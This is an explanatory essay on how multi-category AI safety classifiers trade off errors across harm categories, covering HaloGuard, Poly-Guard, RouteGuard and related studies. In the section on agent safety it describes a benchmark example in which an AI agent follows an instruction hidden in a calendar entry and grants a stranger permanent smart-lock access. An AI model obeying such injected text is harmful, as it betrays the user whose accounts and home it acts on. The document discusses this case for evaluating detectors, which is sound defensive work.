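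The developers wrote 46 policies, 29 covering harmful content and 17 covering harmless content, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. They then had language models write prompts for each subcategory, using real prompts as a guide to style, so they didn't have to wait for rare harms to appear in real traffic. Of the resulting 1.26 million prompts, 35 percent are harmful, 48 percent are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17 percent are ordinary requests.

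Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar words. For instance, a request for help choosing an accelerant for arson might be paired with a question about how fire investigators detect accelerants. A classifier that relies only on the word "accelerant" gets one of the two wrong. The developers always kept both prompts in a pair together, in either the training data or the test data, so that the model couldn't do well on a test prompt merely because it had trained on the counterpart.

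Pairs like these should help a classifier reduce both misses and false positives, but the developers report no comparison with a model trained without them. The nearest evidence comes from their next model, which checks chatbot responses. In one trial reported in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), they relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the model began to classify whole topics as safe.

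The developers then trained a copy of the model on 106,043 new responses, pairing each safe response with an unsafe one to the same prompt, and averaged the copy's parameters with the original's. Across six benchmarks, the false positive rate fell from 23.0 to 14.3 percent and the miss rate from 30.2 to 19.5 percent, with no increase in model size. The gain is probably smaller on unfamiliar texts, because the developers chose what to generate partly by studying the original model's errors on those benchmarks. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of pairing from the effects of extra data or averaging.

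*HaloGuard 1.0* also describes a separate threshold for each of the model's 75 labels, which would let an operator be stricter about high-risk categories, but the released version doesn't have them. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the documentation for the smaller model, gives a single threshold of 0.65 for every category and attributes the published results to it. Astroware published no error rates by harm category, so the published results don't show whether separate thresholds would help.

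### How added languages lowered English recall

The developers wanted the model to cover 46 languages. At first they translated only the harmful prompts, and the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. They then translated harmless prompts too, but without limits these grew to 65.6 percent of the training pool, and the model caught fewer harmful prompts on English benchmarks.

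A change in the mix of labels can do this without making the model worse at ranking texts. Suppose the harmful share of the training data falls from 40 to 25 percent. The odds that a text is harmful fall from 2:3 to 1:3, so a model that learns the new mix halves the odds it gives every text. A prompt that used to score 0.60 now scores 0.43 and drops below a threshold of 0.5. The ROC curve stays the same, and a lower threshold would restore the old recall. A better model would learn that the harmful share differs by language and keep its English scores unchanged.

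The developers instead controlled the mix by capping each non-English language at eight examples per subcategory, setting a similar cap on prompts with altered formatting, and exempting the basic English prompts from cuts. Harmless translations make up 44.7 percent of the released training data. The smaller released model catches 90.5 percent of harmful prompts on the English benchmarks. But the report gives no figure for the earlier mix and no comparison in which only the mix changes, so the size of the loss and the effect of the controls are unknown.

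False positives are still common in other languages. In the report's multilingual test, the smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5 percent of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7 percent in Southeast Asian ones. The larger model did only slightly better, at 60.7 and 52.6 percent. The developers blame thin coverage and note that harmful prompts make up a smaller share of the data in these languages than in English. But that share is even smaller in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the smaller model wrongly flagged only 22.5 percent of safe prompts, so it can't be the whole explanation.

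### Apparent misses and the larger model

The developers reviewed 1,420 of the model's apparent errors on English benchmarks. They judged 51.5 percent to be mistakes in the benchmark labels, 45.6 percent to be real errors and 2.9 percent to be ambiguous. Label mistakes accounted for 77 percent of apparent misses but only 3 percent of apparent false positives. One prompt labeled harmful asked for a joke about men, and another asked for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you".

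Correcting these labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5 to 3.1 percent and its false positive rate from 4.3 to 3.2 percent. Benchmark labels clearly contain many mistakes, but the corrected rates are probably too favourable. The developers judged their own model by their own policy and reviewed only the cases where it disagreed with the benchmark. If the model and the benchmark both wrongly labelled a harmless joke as harmful, the model's answer still counts as correct. A fair audit would also check a sample of the cases where the two agree.

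The effect of model size is harder to establish, because the report gives two different sets of results for the larger model.

| Model and source | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 4 billion, main results | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| 4 billion, audit of errors | 3.5% | 9.6% |

The extra capacity mostly reduced misses according to the main results, but it reduced false positives according to the audit. The larger model's documentation, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, acknowledges the conflict over false positives but doesn't resolve it. The average F1 rose from 90.9 to 92.1, so the larger model may be somewhat better overall.

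The models differed in more than size, however. According to the documentation, Astroware trained the smaller one with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and the larger one by adjusting all of its parameters. The report instead lists full training for both. The recommended thresholds also differ, at 0.65 and 0.50, and that alone could change the balance between the two errors. The comparison doesn't include results by harm category, so it can't show whether a larger model reduces a cross-category tradeoff.

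### Datasets that follow different rules

Developers often combine datasets that define categories differently. Suppose dataset A counts insults against any group as hate speech, while dataset B follows OpenAI's rule and counts insults against unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment. Suppose also that insults against unprotected groups make up 20 percent of A's hate speech and 30 percent of B's harassment. If a classifier labels a share *q* of these insults hate speech and the rest harassment, it misses 20 × (1 − *q*) percent of A's hate speech and 30 × *q* percent of B's harassment.

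Training on more examples from B lowers *q*, so the classifier catches more harassment and misses more hate speech. This looks like a tradeoff between two categories, even if the classifier recognizes all of these insults. Flagging them in both categories doesn't help, because one of the two flags is then a false positive under each dataset's labels. A larger model can't match both sets of labels unless it can distinguish the two datasets' texts. Relabelling both datasets under one policy removes the conflict.

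A classifier can also appear to miss harmful content in a single category because its policy differs from the benchmark's. Under Astroware's policy, a user who only swears at the chatbot hasn't asked for anything harmful, so the model is designed to score the message near zero. A benchmark that labels insults as harmful would count this as a miss, and the developers left one such benchmark out of their evaluation. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of the later model, they attributed 18.1 percent to policy disagreements and 19.4 percent to mislabelled texts, with some errors in both groups.

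Annotators who follow the same policy still make mistakes. If they reverse each label at random with probability *ρ*, the measured difference between harmful and harmless texts shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*ρ*. Measuring that difference equally well then takes about 1/(1 − 2*ρ*)² times as many examples, or 2.8 times as many if 20 percent of labels are wrong. A carelessly labeled category therefore needs more of the budget. Consistent mistakes, such as marking harmless posts in one dialect as offensive, are worse, because more examples with the same mistake only reinforce it.

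### Noise, bias and variance

A developer who sees more errors in one category than another needs to know whether to buy more examples, enlarge the model or fix the labels. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides the difference in error between two groups of people into three parts. The same division works for harm categories if each text-category pair counts as one case.

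Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of data. For a given text, the main prediction is the answer that most of these models give. Noise is the Bayes error, which even the best possible prediction would make. Bias is the extra error when the main prediction differs from the best one, and variance is the effect of individual models departing from the main prediction. If *N*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ and *V*ᵢ are the averages of these contributions over category *i*, then

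error in category *i* = *N*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ + *V*ᵢ,

and the gap between two categories is

|(*N*₁ − *N*₂) + (*B*₁ − *B*₂) + (*V*₁ − *V*₂)|.

Suppose 90 percent of annotators call a post hateful, and eight of ten trained models flag it. The best prediction is to flag it, which disagrees with a random annotator 10 percent of the time, so the noise is 10 percent. The main prediction is the same, so there is no bias. A randomly chosen model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 percent of the time, and variance accounts for the remaining 16 points.

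The next table shows invented averages for two whole categories.

| | Weapons | Hate speech | What usually reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2% | 12% | More context, or clearer rules for annotators |
| Bias | 3% | 4% | A larger or more suitable model |
| Variance | 10% | 2% | More training examples |
| Total error | 15% | 18% | |

The total errors are only 3 points apart, but their causes differ. New examples would help most with weapons, while hate speech needs better labels or more context. With unlimited data and an ideal model, the error would fall to 2 percent for weapons and 12 percent for hate speech. Both categories would improve even though the gap grew from 3 to 10 points, so a widening gap isn't evidence of a tradeoff.

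Chen and colleagues proved that if two groups have different levels of noise, a model can give them equal expected errors only by using additional information or by having more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. They recommend increasing one group's bias as a correction only when there is reason to think the original bias is already as low as possible.

A developer can estimate variance by training the same model on several random samples and comparing the predictions. Separating noise from bias is harder because it requires an estimate of the Bayes error. Noise also depends on the policy's wording. If annotators disagree about insults to chess players only because the policy doesn't mention unprotected groups, adding a sentence about such groups could remove that part of the noise.

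## What experiments on multi-category safety classifiers found

Safety classifiers do much better in some harm categories than in others, but this unevenness also occurs in classifiers with no tradeoff between categories. Better evidence of a tradeoff comes from experiments that compare one model trained on every category with separate models trained on a few categories each.

### How uneven the categories are

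In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples based on the published rules of companies, regulators and professional bodies. Language models wrote texts that each broke a particular rule, as well as harmless texts on the same topics. On the examples based on Instagram's rules, the guard models' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

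F1 combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the true positive rate:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Low precision or low recall lowers the F1 score. For example, a classifier with 70 percent precision that catches only 17 percent of harmful texts scores 0.27.

F1 also depends on the base rate. A classifier that misses 20 percent of weapons requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts has an F1 of 0.57 if 1 percent of texts are weapons requests, and 0.85 if 10 percent are. About half the examples in Poly-Guard are harmful, so a model that flagged everything would score 0.67. The average for hate speech is only slightly higher.

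In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 models on 79,331 texts in eight categories. Average recall ranged from 78 percent for suicide and self-harm to 43 percent for threats. No model was best in every category. MD-Judge caught the most violence (98.9 percent) and Qwen Guard the most threats (72.6 percent). EthicalEye, a small model with 270 million parameters, caught the most profanity (92.3 percent) but only 18.6 percent of violence.

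Differences in labelling may explain some of this range. Human annotators labelled the suicide and self-harm texts, but an automatic toxicity scorer labelled the dataset the naturally occurring threats came from. All the harmless texts also came from that dataset, so there is no way to calculate a separate false positive rate for each category. Qwen Guard wrongly flagged 46 percent of the harmless texts, which helps explain its high recall.

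### Why uneven scores don't establish a tradeoff

Each category has its own best possible ROC curve, so a classifier could reach that curve in every category and still score 0.7 in one and 0.3 in another.

A classifier can detect some harm categories much better than others even when training never makes the categories compete. In *HoloAegis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier on an encoder whose parameters they never adjusted. The encoder turns a text into 384 numbers, and the score depends on whether these are closer to those of typical safe examples or typical unsafe ones. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one) was 0.960 for sexual content but 0.798 for illegal acts.

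The categories shared a limited set of reference points, but increasing their number from 30 to 300 on each side improved the overall result on that dataset only from 0.763 to 0.769. Li and colleagues suggest that sexual content has a distinctive vocabulary, while "illegal acts" combines five different kinds of offence. That seems right, although a handful of categories is little evidence for a general rule.

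A model may also perform poorly in a category because its developer never meant to cover it. Google's ShieldGemma has four categories of its own, and its smallest version caught none of the harmful finance and law examples in Poly-Guard.

Successive versions of Meta's Llama Guard come closer to showing a tradeoff. Between the first and fourth versions, average F1 on the Instagram examples rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between covering new risks and handling common ones. But it is unclear from these scores whether the wider coverage caused the drop, because the fourth version also has a different base model and more parameters, and a shift in how readily it flags texts could change F1 by this much.

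The average F1 scores in Poly-Guard are poor evidence about how model size affects performance. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version, at 0.485 against 0.423. However, the smaller model's F1 and recall imply a precision of 48 to 50 percent in every domain, which is no better than flagging texts at random, since half the examples are harmful. The larger model missed more harmful texts in several domains, but about 80 percent of its flags on social media messages were right.

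### One model against a router and five experts

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested shared and separate models more directly in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They argue that forcing one set of parameters to cover conflicting kinds of harm "inevitably causes task interference", meaning that learning to recognize one kind of threat makes the model worse at recognizing another.

The GuardZoo benchmark has 32,460 texts from nine existing datasets, relabelled under one list of 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled every text, and human annotators decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. About half the texts are unsafe, and 35 percent of the unsafe ones belong to more than one category.

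RouteGuard, their alternative to a single model, works in two steps. A router first reads the text and selects which of five domains need checking: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Agent safety concerns AI systems that take actions, such as deleting a user's email without permission. If the router selects no domain, the system labels the text safe. Otherwise, an expert for each selected domain lists the categories that the text violates, or answers "none", and the system combines the lists.

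This resembles the construction in the proof that separate outputs don't compete, which runs one rule for each category. Unlike that construction, RouteGuard has a shared model at the front, a router that has to recognize all five kinds of threat. A harm that the router misses never reaches an expert.

Mo and colleagues fine-tuned each expert from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and tried routers of three sizes. For comparison, they trained single Qwen3Guard models to identify all 15 categories. The table shows macro F1, the average of the 15 categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The last column adds the router's parameters to those of the five experts.

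| Size of single model or router | Single model | Routed system | Total parameters of routed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.65 | 67.76 | 3.6 billion |
| 4 billion | 69.93 | 70.24 | 7 billion |
| 8 billion | 70.54 | 70.99 | 11 billion |

The routed system leads by 5.1 points at the smallest size, but by less than half a point at the other two.

Rare categories probably account for most of the large gap. Micro F1, which pools the flags from all categories before computing the score, differs by only 0.75 points at that size (69.83 against 70.58). An average gap of 5.1 points across 15 categories is 77 points in total, so near-total failure in one or two rare categories would be enough to produce it. GuardZoo has 2,259 texts that belong only to the hate category but just 70 that belong only to child abuse, so the small single model may have had too few examples to learn the rarest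 categories.

The gaps at the larger sizes may be noise, since the paper gives one score for each system and no margin of error. Suppose the test set had 14 child-abuse texts, and a model caught 10 of them with 4 false alarms. Catching one more would raise that category's F1 from 0.71 to 0.76 and macro F1 by 0.3 points, which is the entire gap at 4 billion parameters.

### Total parameters

The routed system also has more parameters than the single model it is compared with in the table. When the totals are similar, its advantage disappears. The single model scores 69.93 with 4 billion parameters, while the routed system scores 67.76 with 3.6 billion. With 8 billion, the single model scores 70.54, and with 7 billion, the routed system scores 70.24. A single ShieldGemma model with 2 billion parameters scores 69.37 after the same kind of training. An operator with fixed memory therefore has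 little reason to divide the categories, although RouteGuard saves computation by running only the experts it needs.

As a control, Mo and colleagues trained five models of 0.6 billion parameters on all 15 categories, varying only the random seed, and taught a router to pick among them. With the smallest router, choosing two of these general models gave a slightly higher macro F1 than choosing among the five specialists. So at the size where the routed system had its large lead, having several models to choose from was enough to produce that lead, without dividing the categories among them.

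With a 4-billion-parameter router, the specialists did better than the general models, which gained little from the larger router. That makes sense, because a router can more easily learn which expert handles cyberattacks than which of five near-copies will happen to be right.

### Texts from unfamiliar sources

The routed system had a clearer advantage on two datasets that Mo and colleagues kept out of training altogether, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset.

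| System | F1 for safe or unsafe | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 46.43 | 20.55 | 34.59 |
| Single Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| Single Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| Routed system, 4 billion | 66.05 | 31.01 | 53.08 |
| Routed system, 8 billion | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

The single Qwen3Guard models often classified unsafe texts as safe, so they assigned those texts no harm category. The larger model did better than the smaller one on familiar sources but worse on new ones, which looks like overfitting.

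Changing the base model removes much of the gap. A single Llama Guard 3 model recognized unsafe texts about as well as the routed system, and its macro F1 was within about 2 points of that system's. Its micro F1 was still nearly 7 points lower, so routing may well help with new sources. But the same single models had nearly matched the routed system on familiar sources, so this would be a gain in generalization and wouldn't show that one model lacks the capacity to handle all the categories.

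### Where the specialists win and lose

Mo and colleagues also compared specialists with single models of the same size in each domain. Each cell gives the specialist's macro F1 first, then the single model's.

| Domain | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 / 80.64 | 94.86 / 81.58 | 93.62 / 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 / 80.62 | 83.33 / 81.39 | 83.66 / 81.37 |
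| Physical harm | 78.63 / 73.12 | 80.77 / 78.21 | 80.29 / 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 / 82.58 | 81.75 / 82.87 | 83.31 / 82.80 |
| Social risks | 70.66 / 68.94 | 70.66 / 73.45 | 71.82 / 74.23 |

In physical harm, the specialist's lead shrinks from 5.5 points at the smallest model size to 2.6 at the middle size and 2.0 at the largest. Over that range, the single model improved by 5.2 points and the specialist by 1.7. This suggests that the categories compete for limited capacity in a small shared model, since extra capacity should then help the shared model more than the specialist. However, a larger model may also learn better from few examples, and this domain includes rare categories such as child abuse and animal abuse.

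On social risks, which include hate speech, sexual content and misinformation, the single model scores 1.7 points below the specialist at the smallest size but 2.4 points above it at the largest. Training on the other domains seems to help at larger sizes. Royer and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs and sketches, where sharing hurt small networks and helped larger ones. The single model can beat the specialist despite having 11 other categories to learn, which suggests that interference isn't inevitable.

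On agent safety, however, the specialist's lead over the single model shrinks by less than a quarter as model size increases, from 13.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.5 at 8 billion. The smallest specialist beats the largest single model by 11 points. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, because a model with 8 billion parameters should have room for anything that a model with 0.6 billion can learn.

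The gap isn't fundamental either. The specialist scores about 94 from the text alone, so the text must contain enough information to score that high. An operator could run the small agent specialist alongside a shared model to get the benefits of both.

### Smaller choices and different scoring

One possible cause of the agent gap is the answer format. The agent specialist chooses between "agent safety" and "none", whereas the single model must list every category that applies. In one GuardZoo example, an AI agent looks up a doctor's appointment and finds an instruction hidden in the calendar entry. The agent follows the instruction and gives someone permanent access to the user's smart lock. The correct labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. A single model that wrote only "cyberattack" would have flagged the conversation as harmful but still missed agent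 safety.

The mix of training examples could also matter. Only about a tenth of the texts available for training and the familiar-source test come from the three datasets about agents. A specialist trained for that domain may learn to flag such texts more readily, just as a change in the share of harmful examples seems to have affected HaloGuard's recall. Neither of the unfamiliar sources contains records of agents' actions, so the test on those sources can't show whether the specialist's advantage would hold on new agent data.

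The gap is also hard to interpret because the domain scores can't be on the same scale as the overall scores and must come from different texts or a different calculation. The five experts' published lists cover 14 of the 15 categories and leave out terrorism. If we weight the largest single model's domain scores by the number of categories in each domain, they add up to 1,099 points. Even with a score of zero for terrorism, the model's average over 15 categories would be 73.2, but its overall score is 70.54.

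If a domain's score counted only texts that violate a rule in that domain, it would leave out false alarms on all other texts. Agent safety has one category, so its F1 would then depend only on recall, and a specialist could score well by flagging too much. The overall category scores have a similar weakness because they exclude every safe text. On safe and unsafe texts together, Mo and colleagues report higher accuracy for the smallest single model (87.4 percent) than for the smallest routed system (86.3 percent).

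### Forgetting when new categories arrive

Developers often add categories to an existing classifier, so Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one after another. When they fine-tuned the single models on each new domain, the models' category scores fell. For RouteGuard, they trained a new expert for each new domain, left the earlier experts unchanged and updated the router. RouteGuard kept its performance much better than the single models did.

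This decline is known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new domain changes whatever parameters reduce the loss on that domain, and no loss on the older domains limits those changes. Forgetting can happen even in a model with enough capacity to learn every domain.

The earlier two-parameter network shows how. Its weapons loss is *x*² and its hate-speech loss is (*x* + *y*)². Suppose training on weapons alone has brought the network to (0, −3), where the weapons loss is zero. Training on hate speech alone then raises *x* and *y* by equal amounts until their sum is zero, at (1.5, −1.5). The hate-speech loss is now zero, but the weapons loss has risen to 2.25. Training on both losses together would have brought both to zero.

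The sequential experiment doesn't show a limit on joint training, because the same single models scored about 70 at the two larger sizes when they learned all the domains together. The comparison also favoured RouteGuard, since its router trained on a 20 percent sample from every available domain, old and new, while the single models trained on the newly introduced threats. Mixing some old examples into the single models' training might have prevented much of the loss. Frozen experts are still an advantage for a developer who can't keep or reuse old data.

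### Training the same model on one task or several

Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) compare shared and separate training more cleanly in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, a German competition entry. They classified tweets from a right-wing extremist network for four tasks: calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence and criminal defamation. They trained "generalists" on all four tasks and "specialists" on one task each, starting from the same base models. A generalist gets a separate prompt for each task and chooses from the same labels as the specialist, so neither has the advantage of fewer possible answers.

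The researchers report that the specialists performed about as well as the generalists. If that holds, learning the other three tasks neither helped nor hurt much. The base models had between 7 and 128 billion parameters, so the result doesn't rule out competition between tasks in smaller models. Readers can't check the comparison directly, because the published tables give results for either the specialist or the generalist, but not both, for each combination of model, training method and task. The researchers also trained each model only once on each portion of the data.

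All four winning systems combined general and specialist models by majority vote. Models trained in different ways tend to make different mistakes, which a vote can correct. This fits the control experiment with RouteGuard, where several general models did as well as specialist models when the router was small.

Other studies found that joint training helps, but they tested it on closely related judgments. *Beyond Hate* (2026) trained models on posts that combine images and text, using labels for hatefulness, incivility and intolerance. Learning all three together improved the results for each, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. *ProBel* (2026) reports that a model trained on five propaganda detection tasks matched or beat separate models in most settings, but was slightly worse at marking the exact passages. The theory of shared dimensions suggests that related tasks, such as detecting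 hate and intolerance, are the easiest to fit into one model. Weapons requests and hate speech have less in common, so detecting both with one model could be harder.

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses. It predicts six harm categories with a small shared network on top of a fixed encoder. Adding a seventh output, for whether the text is safe overall, consistently improved overall F1, but the paper doesn't report how this affected each category.

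### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have added or removed harm categories in a safety classifier while keeping the model size and training texts fixed, and then reported both error rates for each category. Research on recent guard models varies other things. Feng and colleagues compare scores in eight categories before and after each stage of training, and report the largest gains in malware and disinformation after reinforcement learning. *GLiGuard* tests different ways of combining the model's outputs into a verdict. *SingGuard* can apply only part of its policy to a text, and gpt-oss-safeguard can be asked about one rule at a time, but leaving out rules when classifying a text doesn't undo what either model learned in training. Artificial Analysis' comparison for buyers, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, averages results over three datasets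 and gives none by harm category.

The experiment would need a set of texts that annotators have checked against every category's rule under one policy. Researchers would train one model on all the categories, one on each category alone, and one on each set that leaves out a single category. Each category would have its own yes or no output. To leave out hate speech, for example, researchers would drop its output and labels but keep its texts, so that the weapons output still trained on the same examples. They would then fix the false positive rate in each category, say at 1 percent, and compare the models' miss rates on new texts.

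A classifier might miss fewer weapons requests when it is trained without the hate speech category. If this happens at 0.6 billion parameters but not at 8 billion, limited capacity is the likely cause. If it happens equally at every size, the training method or the loss weights are more likely causes. If the classifier instead misses more weapons requests, training on both categories together helps it detect them. Researchers could also keep all the categories and measure how much weapons detection declines, if at all, as they raise the weight on hate speech.

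With 15 categories, this design needs 31 models. Three model sizes and five random seeds would bring the total to 465 training runs. That is feasible, since Steigerwald and colleagues trained 469 models for their competition entry in roughly 4,000 GPU hours.

Getting a large enough test set may be the harder part. If a classifier misses about 20 percent of harmful texts, a test with 1,000 of them measures that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, but a test with 70 measures it only to within about 9. Most of the differences between RouteGuard's specialists and the single models are smaller than 9 points.

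A pilot could take about 21 hours on an ordinary processor. Tan and colleagues can retrain their classifier in under two minutes on such a processor. Its six categories form 63 possible combinations, and the pilot would train each one with ten random seeds. It would test for competition between categories only in the small network they share, because the encoder beneath that network never changes.
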